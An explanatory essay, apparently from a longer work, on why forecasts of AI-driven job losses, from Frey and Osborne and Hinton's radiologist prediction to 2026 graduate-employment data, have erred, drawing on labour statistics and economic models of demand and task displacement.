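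Meyer (2023) reported in *'Generative AI is not yet an automation technology'* that they also declined to give a new headline figure. They expected AI to make many jobs easier, so that less skilled people could enter them and push down pay, as Uber drivers had pushed down the pay of taxi drivers. This would harm workers without reducing the number of jobs, and neither the 47 nor the 9 per cent figure measures that kind of harm.

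Some of Frey and Osborne's technical judgements are already out of date. In 2013 they thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the following decades, and in 2023 they doubted that AI could produce anything truly original. Broady and colleagues argue that AI has since eased all three bottlenecks, and that newer studies of exposure to language models give high scores to writers, editors and programmers, many of whom Frey and Osborne had considered fairly safe. The 2013 scores may therefore have been too high for some occupations and too low for others.

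### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Frey and Osborne put most healthcare occupations in the low-risk group, but Hinton thought radiologists were in immediate danger. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because a program could learn from far more scans than any person. He added that it might take ten years, but there were "plenty of radiologists already".

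Hinton had a reason to speak so early. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that kept training radiologists until the machines were ready would have several years' worth of doctors they didn't need. But his advice depended on three forecasts: that programs would read scans better than people, that radiologists were needed mostly to read scans, and that demand for scans would not grow enough to offset the labour saved.

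### What imaging AI does in 2026

The first of these forecasts has held up best. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale. According to Chicago Booth Review, these products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen blurred images and help to draft reports. The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) gave a higher count of over 1,000 approved medical uses of AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The two counts probably use different definitions, and neither shows how many hospitals use the products.

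Smithsonian Magazine reports that some programs interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. People misread an estimated 3 to 5 per cent of diagnostic images. But Charles Kahn, a radiologist who edits a journal on AI in the field, told The New York Times that most of the tools "look for one thing", such as a lump in the breast. A chest scan ordered to look for pneumonia may also show a broken rib or an early tumour, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists with such tools would need one for everything a radiologist might notice.

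### More radiologists, and not enough of them

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026). *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, an article in Radiology Business, reports that the Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists grew much faster, by 55 per cent to 400. Few hospitals are as large or as rich as the Mayo Clinic. The article also cites a forecast by the American College of Radiology that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26 per cent over the next 30 years.

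Employers would hire more radiologists if they could find them. The College calls the shortage a "crisis", and some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month. Pay is high. Fortune cites salaries of up to $571,000, although a top salary is poor evidence of how pay has changed.

The shortage makes the employment figures harder to interpret. When hospitals cannot fill their vacancies, the number of radiologists depends on how many people trained years ago, not on how many hospitals want. AI could have reduced the work needed for each scan without any radiologist losing a job, because the time saved would only have shortened the queue. The forecast may also have made the shortage slightly worse, as a doctor writing in The New Republic knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

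### Why radiologists kept their jobs

The usual explanation is that reading a scan is only one of a radiologist's tasks. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to do together, so AI can automate one task without automating the job. Chicago Booth Review applies this to radiologists, who also compare each finding with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report.

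Some people made a similar point soon after Hinton spoke. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. But *Prediction Machines*, the book he later wrote with two colleagues, listed five roles that people would keep for at least the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new equipment, and overruling the machine when a person has information it lacks.

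Bundling explains why the occupation survived but not why it grew. Imagine a department of ten radiologists who spend 40 per cent of their time reading scans. If AI halves the reading time, the department saves a fifth of its hours, and eight radiologists can do the work of ten even though all the other tasks remain. If the number of scans then rises by a quarter, and the other work rises with it, the department needs ten radiologists again. Bundling also gives less protection to radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans, much as typists in a pool were easier to replace than secretaries.

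Rising demand must therefore be a large part of the explanation. Older people need more scans, and the number of Americans aged 65 and over grew by about a quarter between 2016 and 2024, much faster than the number of radiologists. Unlike the growth in demand for cheap cotton, this growth did not depend on the machines, and it was missing from Hinton's argument.

Liability and regulation probably reduced the time that AI saves. A radiologist who signs a report can be sued for missing a tumour, and so has reason to look at the scan even when a program has already read it. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Knowable Magazine that a program with a better average record than a skilled radiologist will still make some mistakes that a person would not. Someone therefore has to check each of its decisions, which takes time. It is hard to say how much liability and regulation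 have mattered, because hospitals would probably have kept their radiologists during a shortage whatever the law allowed.

Slow adoption is the explanation that should reassure radiologists least. A hospital has to buy a product, connect it to its other systems and learn when to trust it. A product that finds only one kind of abnormality may not save enough time to be worth the trouble. Telephone companies took most of a century after the first automatic exchange to replace their operators. If hospitals are still at an early stage of adoption, the past ten years are a poor guide to what will happen to radiologists' jobs in the next twenty.

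### Whether Hinton was wrong only about the date

Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together, with AI making radiologists more efficient.

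There is a reasonable case for this defence. Programs already match radiologists at some of the work and are still improving. Other forecasts, such as Leontief and Duchin's for clerical work, looked badly wrong for years before they came close to the truth.

But the defence covers only the forecast about image analysis. The advice to stop training radiologists was a forecast about jobs, and Hinton's claim that there were already enough of them was wrong regardless of what the machines could do. His newer forecast, that radiologists will work with AI, also changes the prediction itself and not just its date. If AI makes each radiologist more efficient, hospitals may need fewer of them or may order more scans, and Hinton's statement about direction does not settle which.

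A student who took his advice in 2016 gave up a well-paid career in which employers are short of staff. A student who starts training in 2026 will qualify in the early 2030s and may work until the 2060s. The shortage makes the first few of those years look fairly safe, but it is poor evidence about the rest.

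## Forecasts about AI since 2023 and employment up to late 2026

Hinton's advice concerned one occupation, but since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasters have made much broader claims about office work. In March 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Like Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, this figure measured how AI might affect existing tasks, so no later count of jobs could prove it wrong. Other forecasters gave dates for their predictions.

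### Forecasts with a date

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He warned that this could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent over the same period. The five years end in May 2030, so his forecast can be judged by then.

Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, made a much shorter-term forecast. He worried that unemployment among the graduates of 2026 could be the highest "in years", even without a recession. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, the economists Fairlie and Wu (2026) set these warnings beside opposing views. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had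 expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Amodei, Huang and Altman all profit from AI, but it isn't obvious which way that biases them, since a warning about job losses also advertises how capable the product is.

Some economists expected much smaller effects. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would affect only about 5 per cent of tasks in the American economy by 2034. He started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about a fifth of tasks, and assumed that employers would find it profitable in just under a quarter of those. The estimate of profitability came from research on image recognition, so it may be a poor guide to language models.

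Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI is already very capable but that exposure scores are a poor guide to whom it will replace. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. He believes AI could do 95 per cent of his own work as a junior staffer there in the 1990s, but not the chair's job, which consists largely of meetings, briefings and speeches. He also thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, which negotiates policy, are mostly safer than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers. An exposure score for "economists" would be the same for all these people.

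### The November 2026 jobs report

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that the government took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent. It had been 4.6 per cent a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025).

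The two figures come from different surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts payroll jobs from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, and measures unemployment from a survey of about 60,000 households. According to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau's release for October, a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant for payrolls, and about 650,000 for employment in the household survey. A fall of 6,000 therefore means only that the number of jobs hardly changed.

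Payrolls grew slowly in 2026, by an average of 71,000 a month, and by 47,000 a month from September to November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told the agency that 47,000 was enough to keep unemployment from rising because net immigration was close to zero. If job growth was slow because AI had reduced the demand for workers, unemployment should have risen, unless people had stopped looking for work.

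The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, and the participation rate, its share of the population aged 16 and over, fell to 61.8 per cent. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year.

The one-million figure is probably wrong. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that the Bureau adopts new population estimates every January but does not correct the earlier months, so comparing November 2026 with November 2025 mixes two population estimates. In an experimental series that applies the new estimates to the old months, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year. That is still slow compared with the year before, when it grew by more than a million, and the next population estimates may change these figures again.

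Economists read the same report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and pointed out that hourly pay had risen by 3 per cent in a year while prices had risen by 3.7 per cent. The slow pay growth is some evidence against Weinberg's view, because employers who are short of workers usually have to raise pay faster than prices.

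### People the unemployment rate leaves out

The household survey counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, could start a job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. It classes most other people without a job as outside the labour force. In October 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed, and another 6.0 million wanted a job but had not looked recently or were unavailable. Counting the second group as unemployed too would have raised the unemployment rate from 4.1 to 7.4 per cent.

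The rate can therefore fall even when nobody finds work. Suppose 90 of 100 graduates have jobs and ten are looking, so unemployment is 10 per cent. If five of the ten give up or enrol for another degree, the rate drops to 5.3 per cent. If those five start looking again, it returns to 10 per cent, although nobody has lost a job. For this reason, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* argues against blaming AI for graduates' troubles based on the unemployment rate alone.

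The share of people in work avoids this problem, but the share for all adults also falls as the population ages. Economists often prefer the share for people aged 25 to 54, which was 80.7 per cent in November, unchanged from October. However, that measure leaves out nearly everyone who has just graduated, and Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to language models and divided them into five groups.

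They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

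The 19 per cent figure is the gap between two groups, not a fall in employment. The table applies the changes to 100 workers aged 22 to 25.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In more exposed occupations | 57 | 51 |
| In less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

A young person who would once have joined a call centre but now works in a warehouse widens the gap between the two groups twice, by lowering employment in one and raising it in the other. When telephone companies stopped hiring operators, young women's employment hardly changed, because restaurants and offices hired young women instead. In the ADP data, by contrast, young workers' total employment fell by 2 per cent while every older age group's grew.

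The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. About a quarter of the people in a four-year age band grow out of it every year, so a hiring slowdown shrinks that group quickly, while a 45-year-old already in a job stays in the count.

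This suggests that slower hiring, rather than AI, could explain the gap. American employers have been hiring and dismissing fewer people since 2022, and graduates, who mostly enter exposed occupations, depend on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't need a degree, where exposed and unexposed workers rely more equally on new hiring.

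They also looked at how people use AI, using Anthropic's published data on conversations with Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not in those where people mostly work on tasks with it. This is some of their best evidence that AI is involved, although the data cover only one company's product and were classified by Claude itself.

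### Other explanations for the gap

In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming said that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. He suspects the cause is remote work, which makes new employees harder to train. A New York Fed analysis also found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

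Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even among occupations that are hard to do from home. But the exposed occupations in that group include bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks, and employers were cutting tellers and bookkeeping clerks long before language models existed. Leaving out technology firms or allowing for rising interest rates made little difference to the results.

Young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. It is hard to say which figure is better. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

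The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other young workers in 2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had returned them to their pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so a simple return to normal does not explain the further loss of about 17 points.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than unexposed ones. Some young people may have found office work in schools and hospitals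 outside the ADP sample. Part of the difference may also come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

Earlier versions of the paper led with a decline of 13 per cent, and later 16 per cent, after allowing for how each firm was doing. Those estimates were sensitive to how the researchers processed the data, so the paper now leads with the simpler gap, which widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they do not regard this or any single study as definitive.

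Other researchers have found mixed results. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), from the same Stanford laboratory, describes a study by Tucker that used government records and found fewer early-career hires in exposed industries soon after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment, some of that decline may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis, by contrast, found that employment rose in exposed sectors.

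### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu tested something close to Fink's forecast. They used the government's household survey to measure unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates are looking for work and unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher than during the rest of the year.

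Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher with them included, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026. Unemployment was somewhat related to whether an occupation allowed remote work, which fits Deming's explanation better than Amodei's.

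The "Canaries" paper and this one can both be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but sells insurance instead isn't counted as a programmer, but she isn't unemployed either. In the table above, a gap of 19 per cent between occupations went with a fall of only two jobs in every hundred.

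They also use different starting points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure change since November 2022, whereas Fairlie and Wu ask whether 2026 was worse than the four years before it. A slow deterioration since 2022 would already have affected most of those earlier summers, and there are signs that one occurred. Zahn (2026) reported in May, in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, that unemployment was 5.6 per cent among recent graduates and 4.2 per cent overall, when four years earlier the two rates had been almost the same.

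The household survey reaches few recent graduates in any month, so sampling error could hide a modest rise, and a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that nothing happened. Fairlie and Wu also exclude anyone still studying, so graduates who respond to a poor job market by staying on for a master's degree are not counted, even under the broader definition.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This gives little support to the idea that AI is the main cause of graduates' unemployment. The Stanford institute SIEPR thinks AI may still be doing harm that economy-wide figures don't easily reveal. It reports that personnel managers see the effects mostly in merged roles and in jobs that firms avoid filling.

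### More code without as much more software

AI can make a task much faster without making a firm much more productive. In a 2026 study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised the number of software releases.

Suppose, for example, that a release takes 100 hours of work: 30 to write the code and 70 to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what goes wrong. If AI makes writing the code three times as fast, that part takes 10 hours and the whole release takes 80. The same team can then make only 25 per cent more releases.

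Output per worker in the identity has to be measured in what customers buy. A forecaster who measured it in lines of code would conclude that the firm needed only a third as many programmers. Measured in releases, output per worker rose by 25 per cent, so the firm needs a fifth fewer hours of work for the same output. If it can sell 25 per cent more software, it needs just as many people as before.

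The difference may not last. If AI also halves the other 70 hours, a release takes 45 hours and the team can make more than twice as many releases as it did at first. AI could then eventually change the number of programmers a firm needs by more than the early gains in coding suggested.

### Which forecasts can be judged yet

Fink's worry did not come true. Unemployment among the class of 2026 was high enough to be unpleasant for many of them, but not unusual for a summer. Altman was also wrong, by his own account, to expect faster displacement.

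Amodei's forecast could still come true, but not on its shortest timeline, because unemployment was little above 4 per cent one year after he spoke. A rate of 10 per cent would mean about 17 million unemployed Americans, about 10 million more than in November 2026. His forecast about jobs is harder to check, because no statistical agency counts "entry-level white-collar jobs". The nearest measure is employment among young workers in exposed occupations, which fell 11 per cent in three and a half years. At the same pace, the fall since 2022 would reach about 22 per cent by May 2030, less than half of what he warned of.

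However, there is little reason to expect the pace to stay the same. Marc Andreessen, whose firm dismissed the fear of an "AI job apocalypse", has argued that companies were using AI as a scapegoat for job cuts, because before December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. But if he is right, the payroll data up to June 2026 cover only about six months in which AI could have replaced many of those workers, so the lack of widespread losses in the data is not very reassuring. Forecasts of AI that can do nearly all work are about systems that employers do not yet have.

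Small effects would be very hard to see in the national totals. CBS News (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 170,000 people. It also reports that companies had linked AI to nearly 50,000 of the roughly 300,000 job cuts announced so far that year. The companies gave these explanations themselves, and some may have cited AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales.

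Some changes don't affect the number of jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models appeared, workers highly exposed to AI have become slower to find jobs and to switch employers, compared with other workers. Those who stay with their employer have been changing what they do within their jobs more often. A worker who is afraid to leave, or whose job now consists of checking a program's output, still counts as employed.

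Jobs that firms decide not to offer are the hardest effect to measure. A dismissed worker appears in payroll records and perhaps in an unemployment claim, but when a firm that used to take on ten trainees a year takes only six, it leaves no record of the other four. They may be working elsewhere, studying or living with their parents.

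## Why the predicted totals were wrong: cheaper goods, changed jobs and new occupations

Forecasters of job losses usually assume that output, the content of each job, the list of occupations and the time it takes to adopt new machines will stay the same. In the past all four changed, but which change mattered most varied by trade.

| Case | Assumption that failed most | What happened |
|---|---|---|
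| Cotton industry from 1780 | Output | Cheap cotton found many more buyers |
| Hand-loom weavers | Time | The power loom took more than 30 years to ruin them |
| American employment in the 1960s | Output | Total spending grew fast enough to employ more people |
| Typists | Job content | Managers began typing their own letters |
| Clerical share of American jobs | Time | The predicted fall came about two decades late |
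| Bank tellers | Output | Banks opened more branches, then customers stopped visiting |
| Radiologists | Job content and output | Reading scans was only part of the job, and demand for scans grew |

Some of these errors made the forecast too optimistic. For example, forecasters who assumed that typists would go on doing the typing predicted too few job losses. The table leaves out bookkeeping clerks because companies had little use for extra bookkeeping, so simple subtraction predicted their job losses fairly well.

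New occupations do not appear in any row of the table because they do not change the number of weavers or typists. They do greatly affect total employment, which is one reason forecasts of the total have been less accurate than forecasts for a named trade.

### When a lower price creates jobs

Jobs equal output divided by output per worker, so a machine's effect on its own industry depends on how far sales rise. Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost, that competition keeps its price equal to that cost, and that pay stays the same. If output per worker rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by about 1 per cent. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales then rise. Subtracting the growth in output per worker from the growth in sales gives the change in jobs:

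change in jobs ≈ (elasticity − 1) × growth in output per worker

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) derives the formula. For example, if output per worker grows by 2 per cent, a price elasticity of demand of 1.5 means about 1 per cent more jobs, and an elasticity of 0.5 means about 1 per cent fewer.

Large changes require the exact formula. When output per worker doubles, the price halves, sales change by a factor of 2<sup>elasticity</sup> and jobs by a factor of 2<sup>elasticity − 1</sup>. The table applies this formula to the earlier chair factory with 100 workers.

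| | Price | Chairs sold per week | Chairs per worker | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | $50 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | $25 | 1,414 | 20 | 71 |
| After, elasticity 1 | $25 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| After, elasticity 1.5 | $25 | 2,828 | 20 | 141 |

A forecaster who keeps output fixed in effect assumes an elasticity of zero, which would leave 50 jobs. Bessen points out that where the elasticity is above 1, faster progress creates jobs faster, so the formula also contradicts the common belief that faster progress must destroy more jobs.

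The formula overstates employment when wages are only part of the cost. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, wages make up 40 per cent of the price of a chair, and other costs stay the same. Doubling output per worker then lowers the price by only 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 40 per cent and the factory needs 70 workers, not 141. The elasticity would have to be about 3.1 to save all 100 jobs. The price may not fall at all if the firm has no competitors, as happened when telephone companies introduced dialling and raised their charges.

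### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen used the formula to explain a puzzle about three American industries. In 1958 cotton and synthetic weaving employed more than 300,000 production workers and steelmaking more than 500,000. By 2011 weaving employed 16,000 and steelmaking 100,000. Yet both industries, like car-making, had added workers for more decades than they had lost them. Output per worker rose quickly throughout, so the losses after 1958 do not show that better machines necessarily destroy jobs.

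Growth in the textile, steel and car industries sped up after an invention made each product much cheaper to produce. American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process reached the United States in 1856, and Henry Ford introduced his assembly line in 1913. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold.

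Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand near the beginning and end of each industry's records.

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

With a demand elasticity of 0.02, doubling output per worker eliminates almost half the jobs, whereas in 1810 the same improvement would have more than doubled the number of jobs.

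Bessen explains the fall with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 that people put a product to many uses and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy a second set, then curtains. Eventually they have all the cloth they want, and further price cuts hardly increase sales.

An invented example reproduces the rise and fall. People have ten uses for cloth, each requiring the same amount. The uses are worth $1, $2 and so on up to $10 a yard, and people buy cloth for every use worth at least the price.

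| Output per worker | Price per yard | Uses people buy cloth for | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | $5.00 | 6 | 300 |
| 4 | $2.50 | 8 | 200 |
| 8 | $1.25 | 9 | 113 |
| 16 | $0.63 | 10 | 63 |

Output per worker doubles at each step. The first doubling triples the number of jobs, and each later one reduces it. A forecaster who projected either trend forward at the wrong moment would have been wrong about whether jobs would rise or fall, as well as by how much.

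Bessen's estimates of demand fit the historical figures very closely, but he chose the shape of the demand curve knowing what had happened, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. He calls the elasticities very rough. His calculation leaves out new substitutes and the jobs lost to imports in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. Rising incomes also helped people buy more, though prices probably mattered more for cloth. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold.

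British cotton had followed a similar course, and its job growth nearly stopped after 1830.

### What buyers do with the money they save

In the chair factory example, customers' savings can pay for as many jobs elsewhere as the factory lost. Before the machine, customers spent $50,000 a week on chairs, and that money paid 100 workers $500 each. If the elasticity is 0.5, they spend about $35,400 a week after the machine arrives, and the factory employs 71 people. That leaves customers about $14,600 a week, enough to pay $500 each to 29 people, the same number who lost their jobs.

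The same arithmetic applies when demand is strong. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend about $70,700 on chairs, and the factory hires 41 more people. If customers pay the extra $20,700 by buying fewer restaurant meals and haircuts, about 41 jobs disappear in those businesses. In this simple economy, total employment is unchanged in both cases, and people get more goods for the same work.

In real economies, the factory's owners may keep part of the saving as profit, and neither they nor the customers have to spend it soon. They may also spend some of it on imports, or on things such as land that take little labour to provide. The arithmetic works only if total spending keeps up, which was the main point in dispute in the 1930s and again in the 1960s.

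The money can also move to industries that spend a larger share of it on labour than the one it left. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of American farming. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced so much manual work that labour's share of farming's value added (sales minus the cost of materials and services) fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Meanwhile, production and workers moved into industry, where labour's share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

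This was partly luck. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the move of American production from manufacturing to services after 1987 brought almost no such gain, because labour's share was similar in both.

### Jobs that lost only some of their tasks

Lower prices can protect a worker's job only if the product still needs some human work, and in the past it nearly always did. Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. Most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because another technology had replaced it, as with telegraph operators. He attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, mainly to automation.

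However, an occupation can survive while losing most of its jobs. The United States still has typists, but fewer than a tenth as many as in the 1980s. Bessen's count shows that machines rarely eliminated all of an occupation's work, but it is little guide to how many people the surviving occupations employed.

The effect on employment depends heavily on whether a machine does most of a job or all of it. If a machine cuts the working time needed for each chair by half, output per worker can double. A cut of 90 per cent can raise it tenfold, and a cut of 99 per cent a hundredfold. If prices fell in step and elasticity stayed at 1.5, the factory's 100 jobs would become 141, then 316, then 1,000. Once the machine did the last 1 per cent of the work as well, there would be no jobs left, however many chairs people wanted.

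No real industry would follow this path all the way, because people would run out of uses for chairs long before they bought a thousand times as many. But the example shows why an exposure score is hard to convert into a number of jobs. A higher score can mean more jobs in an industry whose customers still want much more, and fewer in one whose customers already have enough.

### Displacement and reinstatement

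The elasticity formula covers tasks people already do, and Acemoglu and Restrepo add the tasks people have yet to take up. They model production as a series of tasks, numbered so that people's advantage over machines grows with the number. At any time, firms use the tasks between *N* − 1 and *N*. Machines do those up to *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of value added is then *N* − *I*.

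Suppose *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, so that labour receives 60 per cent. If automation raises *I* to 0.46, labour's share falls to 54 per cent, a change that Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. If new tasks that people do better than machines then raise *N* to 1.06, labour's share returns to 60 per cent, which they call the reinstatement effect.

Both kinds of change also make firms more productive, so firms produce more and need more of the tasks that people still do. Employers' total spending on labour equals value added multiplied by labour's share of it.

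| | Value added | Labour's share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | 60% | $60.00 |
| Automation raises output by 3% | $103 | 54% | $55.62 |
| Automation raises output by 20% | $120 | 54% | $64.80 |
| Automation raises output by 3%, and new tasks appear | $103 | 60% | $61.80 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers have more to fear from "so-so technologies" than from brilliant ones. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker displaces just as much labour as a brilliant one but adds little output. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced staff but saved little because it was generally worse than human service. They also expect automation to do less harm where workers are scarce and well paid, because each replacement saves more money.

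They estimated both effects for the United States from the accounts of several dozen industries.

| Average change per year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Output per head of population | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total pay per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |

From 1947 to 1987, the displacement of workers by machines and their reinstatement in new tasks almost exactly cancelled out, and total pay grew as fast as output. After 1987, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement. Over thirty years, the difference left demand for labour about 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

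Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the automation and creation of tasks from changes in labour's share of each industry's value added. They removed the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, then counted a remaining fall as displacement and a remaining rise as reinstatement. A fall could have other causes, such as firms with little competition taking larger profits. The estimates also measure pay, not the number of jobs. About 40 million more Americans were in work in 2017 than in 1987, even though displacement exceeded reinstatement throughout that period.

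### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looks for new work more directly, in the job titles that Americans give to the census. People describe their occupation in their own words, and clerks match each answer to an index of about 35,000 titles. When a title that fits nothing in the index keeps appearing, the clerks' managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in 1900 and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000.

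Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index up to 2018. They used software to find titles that had no earlier counterpart, then checked them by hand and removed those that only reworded existing titles. They did not count "Software applications developer", for example, because "Software developer" was already listed. They estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans in work in 2018 had a job title added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

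A forecaster in 1940 who knew exactly which jobs machines would take could therefore still not have named much of the work people did in 2018. But the figure is not enough to show that machines create as many jobs as they destroy, though some people use it that way.

The 60 per cent is an estimate, because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that each occupation's workers were spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work, even if hardly anyone held those titles yet.

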